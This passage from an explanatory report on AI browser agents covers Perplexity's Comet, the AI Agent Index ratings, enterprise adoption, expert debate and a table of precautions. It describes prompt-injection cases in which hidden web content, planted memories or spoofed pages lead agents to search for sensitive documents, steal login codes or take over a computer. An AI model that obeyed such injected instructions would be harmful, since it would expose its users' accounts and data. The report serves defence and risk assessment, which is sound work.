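None of this advice is legally binding. The five countries' agencies "strongly recommend" their measures, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* describes the Singaporean addendum as informational and not mandatory. Employees are more likely to be bound by their employer's own policy. Some institutions have begun warning their staff about browser agents. University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* describes a hypothetical attack in which a hidden instruction on a harmless website leads a staff member's agent to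 search university systems for sensitive documents.

By the end of 2025, companies had Gartner's advice and the UK agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The joint guidance and both Singaporean documents came later.

### Comet in the AI Agent Index

Companies that want to assess a browser depend partly on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including five that are browser-based. It is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, and not on tests of the agents.

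The Index rates autonomy by how much the user is involved. At level 1, the user directs the work and makes the decisions; at level 5, the agent works alone while the user observes. Comet received levels 4 to 5, the highest rating in the Index, because a user could not easily intervene once it had started a task. ChatGPT Agent, a related OpenAI product that asked for approval before steps such as checkout, received levels 2 to 4. A high rating means that the user has fewer chances to stop a misled agent, though it does not measure how easily an attacker can mislead one.

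Comet's rating may be out of date, because Perplexity made the agent ask for confirmation more often in February 2026. Guardio had already seen Comet leave some checkouts to the user in August 2025, so the Index was probably too absolute in describing an agent that carries on without asking.

Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, no account of how Perplexity contained the agent beyond defences against prompt injection, and no documented testing by outsiders. The last finding is now out of date. No outside testing was publicly documented at the cut-off date, but Trail of Bits had already attacked Comet for Perplexity in April 2025. Its audit became public in February 2026 and covers a version from before the launch. Wang and colleagues and Zenity have since published independent tests too.

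Comet was typical in this respect. The Index found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents and no published internal safety results for 25. Safety information was missing slightly more often for business agents than for browser agents.

The Index also describes practices that affect how easily thefts can be traced. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a shop or bank confirm that the agent sent them. Six others used browser identifiers that made their visits look like a person's.

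### How many organisations use AI browsers

The best available figures on use come from Cyberhaven, which sells data security software. Soon after Atlas came out, Cyberhaven reported that at least one employee had downloaded it in 27.7 per cent of enterprises, that 1.7 per cent of company Macs had it, and that companies had downloaded it 62 times as often as Comet. These figures come from the vendor's own data and count downloads, so they don't show how many people kept using the browser or turned on agent mode. They do support the critics' point that employees had started using AI browsers before many companies could have set a policy.

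Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. The analyst firm Omdia surveyed 400 IT and security professionals in North America for Google Cloud. Nine in ten called browser security a top-five priority, and 92 per cent of organisations allowed employees to use public generative AI. Google sells browser management tools, so it has an interest in the finding about browser security.

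Neither result shows how people who use AI browsers see the risk. The professionals in Omdia's survey might be worried about malicious extensions or ordinary phishing when they call browser security a priority.

### The case that the danger is manageable

Developers of AI browsers don't claim that their agents are immune to prompt attacks. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, continuous testing and fast updates, and Anthropic and Google take broadly similar positions, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025).

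The strongest evidence for this view is the fall in Anthropic's attack success rates between 2025 and 2026. The lack of confirmed thefts through browser agents is weaker evidence, because such thefts are hard to recognise. That difficulty also makes rapid response less useful against an email written for one person than against a campaign that hits thousands, and rapid response can't help the first victims.

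People who have attacked these products are more pessimistic. David Kohlbrenner, who tested seven of them with Roesner, said in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* that even fairly knowledgeable users shouldn't trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank login, though the products might become trustworthy in time. Zenity's Michael Bargury told the Black Hat audience that instructions telling a model what not to do are mostly useless, and that developers should build firm limits into code. Zenity sells controls for agents, but Kohlbrenner, who sells none, reached a similar conclusion.

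### Precautions

Gartner, the national agencies and Kohlbrenner agree most clearly on keeping agents away from sensitive accounts. For an individual, this means not using agent mode in a browser logged in to email, a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or a shop with a saved card. A separate browser profile makes this easier. Someone who uses ChatGPT's Chrome extension, for example, can install it only in a second profile and log in there only to the sites a task needs.

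Advice on extensions is older and applies to any browser. Paderborn University's *Web browser settings*, which credits Germany's federal cyber security office, tells users to install only the extensions they absolutely need. Makologics advises users of agentic browsers to check addresses and commands before trusting them. It is safer to open a bank's site from a saved bookmark than from a link the assistant provides. Users should copy installation commands from the software maker's own site, and should not run a command if they can't tell what it does and the assistant is their only source for it.

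Xu also recommends watching the agent, but this works better for catching a wrong purchase than a theft, which can happen too quickly for the user to stop. In Bargury's demonstration, an attack took over a computer in about five seconds.

| Precaution | Attacks it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No agent mode where the user is logged in to money or mail | Theft of emailed login codes, as in Brave's Reddit attack; unwanted purchases | False answers; misuse of any other account the agent can reach |
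| Separate profile for the agent | The same attacks, even if the user forgets which accounts are open in her everyday profile | Files and programs on the computer |
| Few extensions | AI sidebar spoofing; BragJack | A trusted extension that an attacker later buys or takes over |
| Links checked by hand | The false Binance page; Guardio's phishing email | HashJack, which uses a site's real address |
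| Commands checked by hand | The altered Homebrew guide | Commands the agent runs without showing them |
| Stored memories and history deleted regularly | False memories and planted browsing history | Attacks that finish within one session |
| Prompt updates | Attacks on known flaws in Chromium | Prompt injection; flaws the developer has been slow to patch |
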